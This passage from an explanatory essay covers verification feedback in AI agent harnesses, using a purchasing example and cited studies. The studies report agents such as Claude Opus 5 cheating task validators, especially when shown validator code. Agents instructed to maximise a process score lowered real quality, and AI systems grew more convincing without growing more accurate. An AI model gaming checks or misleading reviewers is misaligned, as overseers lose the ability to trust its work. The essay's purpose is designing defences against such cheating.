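A message that helps an honest agent fix its work can also show a less honest one how to pass without fixing it. In Ray and Goyal's games, listing the permitted alternatives more than doubled the number of wins. The purchasing agent got the code FAC-10 from a similar list. Some harnesses put no limit on such help. *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses* (2026) includes instructions for a reviewing model that runs the agent's work and compares the result with the task's requirements. The agent then receives, word for word, the reviewer's account of what is missing and how to fix it.

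Zeng and colleagues found that seeing a validator's code can greatly help an agent that is trying to cheat. On 102 tasks from the Terminal Bench benchmark, Claude Opus 5 cheated successfully in 69.9% of attempts without the code and 99.3% with it. After the researchers repaired the validators, the rates fell to 12.1% and 63.1%. A rejection message should have a smaller effect, because it reveals much less than the full code and most agents are not told to cheat.

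The conflict also depends on the requirement. If the company only wants dates in the form YYYY-MM-DD, revealing the date rule does no harm, because an agent that learns to pass the check has learned what the company wants. The list of department codes is different because it shows which codes will pass but not which department should pay. For that field, the message could say whose code to enter without listing the codes. An honest agent could then look up the code or ask for it, while an agent looking for any code that passes would learn less.

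*GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) tested a different compromise. Its agents built models that make predictions from tables of data, such as which customers a bank will lose. Hidden validators checked the agents' methods, for example whether they had dealt with missing values or used off-limits data. After each step, the agent learned whether its code had run and received abstract hints about unresolved problems, but the hints never revealed exactly how the validators detected them. The agent also received a score on validation data whenever the harness tested a model.

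In one run, an agent's plan did not say how it would measure success, so the agent received a hint to name the metric it would optimize. The researchers kept the detectors hidden because an agent that knew them could satisfy them without doing the work, for instance by running the command that counts missing values and then leaving the gaps unfilled. But the hint about the metric had the same weakness, because it was specific enough for the agent to satisfy with one sentence.

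The harness combined the results into a process score, with 55% of the weight on predictive performance and the rest on the plan and the quality of the process. A serious violation, such as tampering with protected data, reduced the score for that step to zero. At the end, the harness tested the chosen model once on hidden data. The table shows the results of this test for eight language models. A score of 0 matches a trivial prediction, and a score of 1 matches a reference model. Runs without a final score count as 0 in the first column.

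| How the agent worked | All runs | Runs with a final score |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 0.536 | 0.604 |
| Eight separate attempts, keeping the best | 0.686 | 0.716 |
| Continuous work, with errors and validation scores but no hints | 0.527 | 0.762 |
| Continuous work in stages, with abstract hints | 0.754 | 0.779 |

Agents given abstract hints did best, mainly because they finished properly more often. They produced a valid final result in 96.9% of runs, compared with 69.2% for agents that worked continuously without hints. They also had named stages and instructions about how to proceed, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the hints. The results show that agents can repair their work with abstract hints, but not whether such hints work as well as detailed messages, because no group received messages revealing the exact detectors.

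Tsymbalov and colleagues also told agents to maximize the process score. With the criteria hidden, the process score rose by 0.003 and quality on the hidden test fell by 0.050. When the agents also knew the names of the criteria, the process score rose by 0.014 and quality fell by 0.039. Quality fell less when the names were disclosed, so these figures don't show that hiding the criteria protects quality. But names reveal much less than detectors, and disclosing the detectors might produce a different result.

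In a stricter test, the researchers told agents to treat the process score as their only goal and deliberately not solve the task. The process score fell by 0.027 and quality fell by 0.083. The large weight on predictive performance may have helped, because an agent could not easily earn a high score from the other criteria alone. There was also no sign that agents had overfitted their models to the feedback, since average results in every group were at least as good on the hidden data as on the validation data.

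### What other checks cost

The company can leave the result of a check out of the agent's feedback, change its checks over time, or examine what happened after the order went out.

| Method | With purchase orders | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out checks | A buyer compares accepted orders with the requests and keeps the verdicts from the agent | The agent can't use the verdicts to improve |
| Changing checks | The company adds a rule that the ordering department must pay | A new rule may reject correct orders |
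| Review of outcomes | The company compares deliveries and invoices with the requests | Mistakes come to light late, and records may be incomplete |

A held-out check stops being held out once somebody uses its results to correct the agent or edit its notes. The company would then need new test orders, which can take a lot of work to write. Zhao and colleagues used an average of 93 hidden tests per task, compared with 59 visible ones. They caution that a small gap between results on the visible and hidden tests doesn't prove that a program is correct, because even the hidden tests cover only some of its possible uses.

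Changing the validator can make knowledge of its old weaknesses less useful. When Zeng and colleagues gave Opus 5 publicly documented ways to cheat, it succeeded in 95.4% of attempts on the original Terminal Bench tasks. After they moved the validator to a separate workspace, Opus 5 succeeded in 18.3% of attempts with the same guidance and 30.1% without it, so the outdated advice may have distracted the model.

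The researchers then had a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Luna, alternate between searching for remaining weaknesses and repairing them. Before accepting a repair, the system checked that known correct solutions still passed and that a fresh agent could still solve the task. These safeguards proved important in a simpler version that repaired each validator only once:

| Validator | Successful cheating by Opus 5 | Ordinary attempts that passed |
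|---|---|---|
| Original | 69.9% | 93.1% |
| One repair, without safeguards | 18.6% | 83.0% |
| One repair, with safeguards | 24.5% | 93.8% |
| Repeated search and repair, with safeguards | 12.1% | 91.2% |

A single repair without safeguards blocked more cheating than one with safeguards, but it also rejected more ordinary work. Repeated repairs reduced cheating further with only a small loss, but required many more model calls. The purchasing company could easily copy the main safeguard by running a file of known correct orders through every new version of its validator.

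Reviewing outcomes can catch faults that no rule covers, such as gloves from a stationer that turn out to be unsuitable for cell culture. But the reviewer needs good evidence. In one case from *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?*, a model judge gave no verdict when the record left out a tool call, and answered yes once the researchers restored the call. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) describes a reviewer that must support each verdict with evidence it has verified. If it runs out of budget before settling a criterion, the criterion counts as unmet and is flagged for missing evidence. Under that rule, a correct purchase order could fail the review because the invoice was missing.

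Human reviewers can also be misled. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites an experiment in which feedback made AI systems better at convincing people that their answers were correct, without making the answers more accurate. The buyer should therefore check the delivered gloves and the account charged for them rather than rely on the agent's summary of the order.
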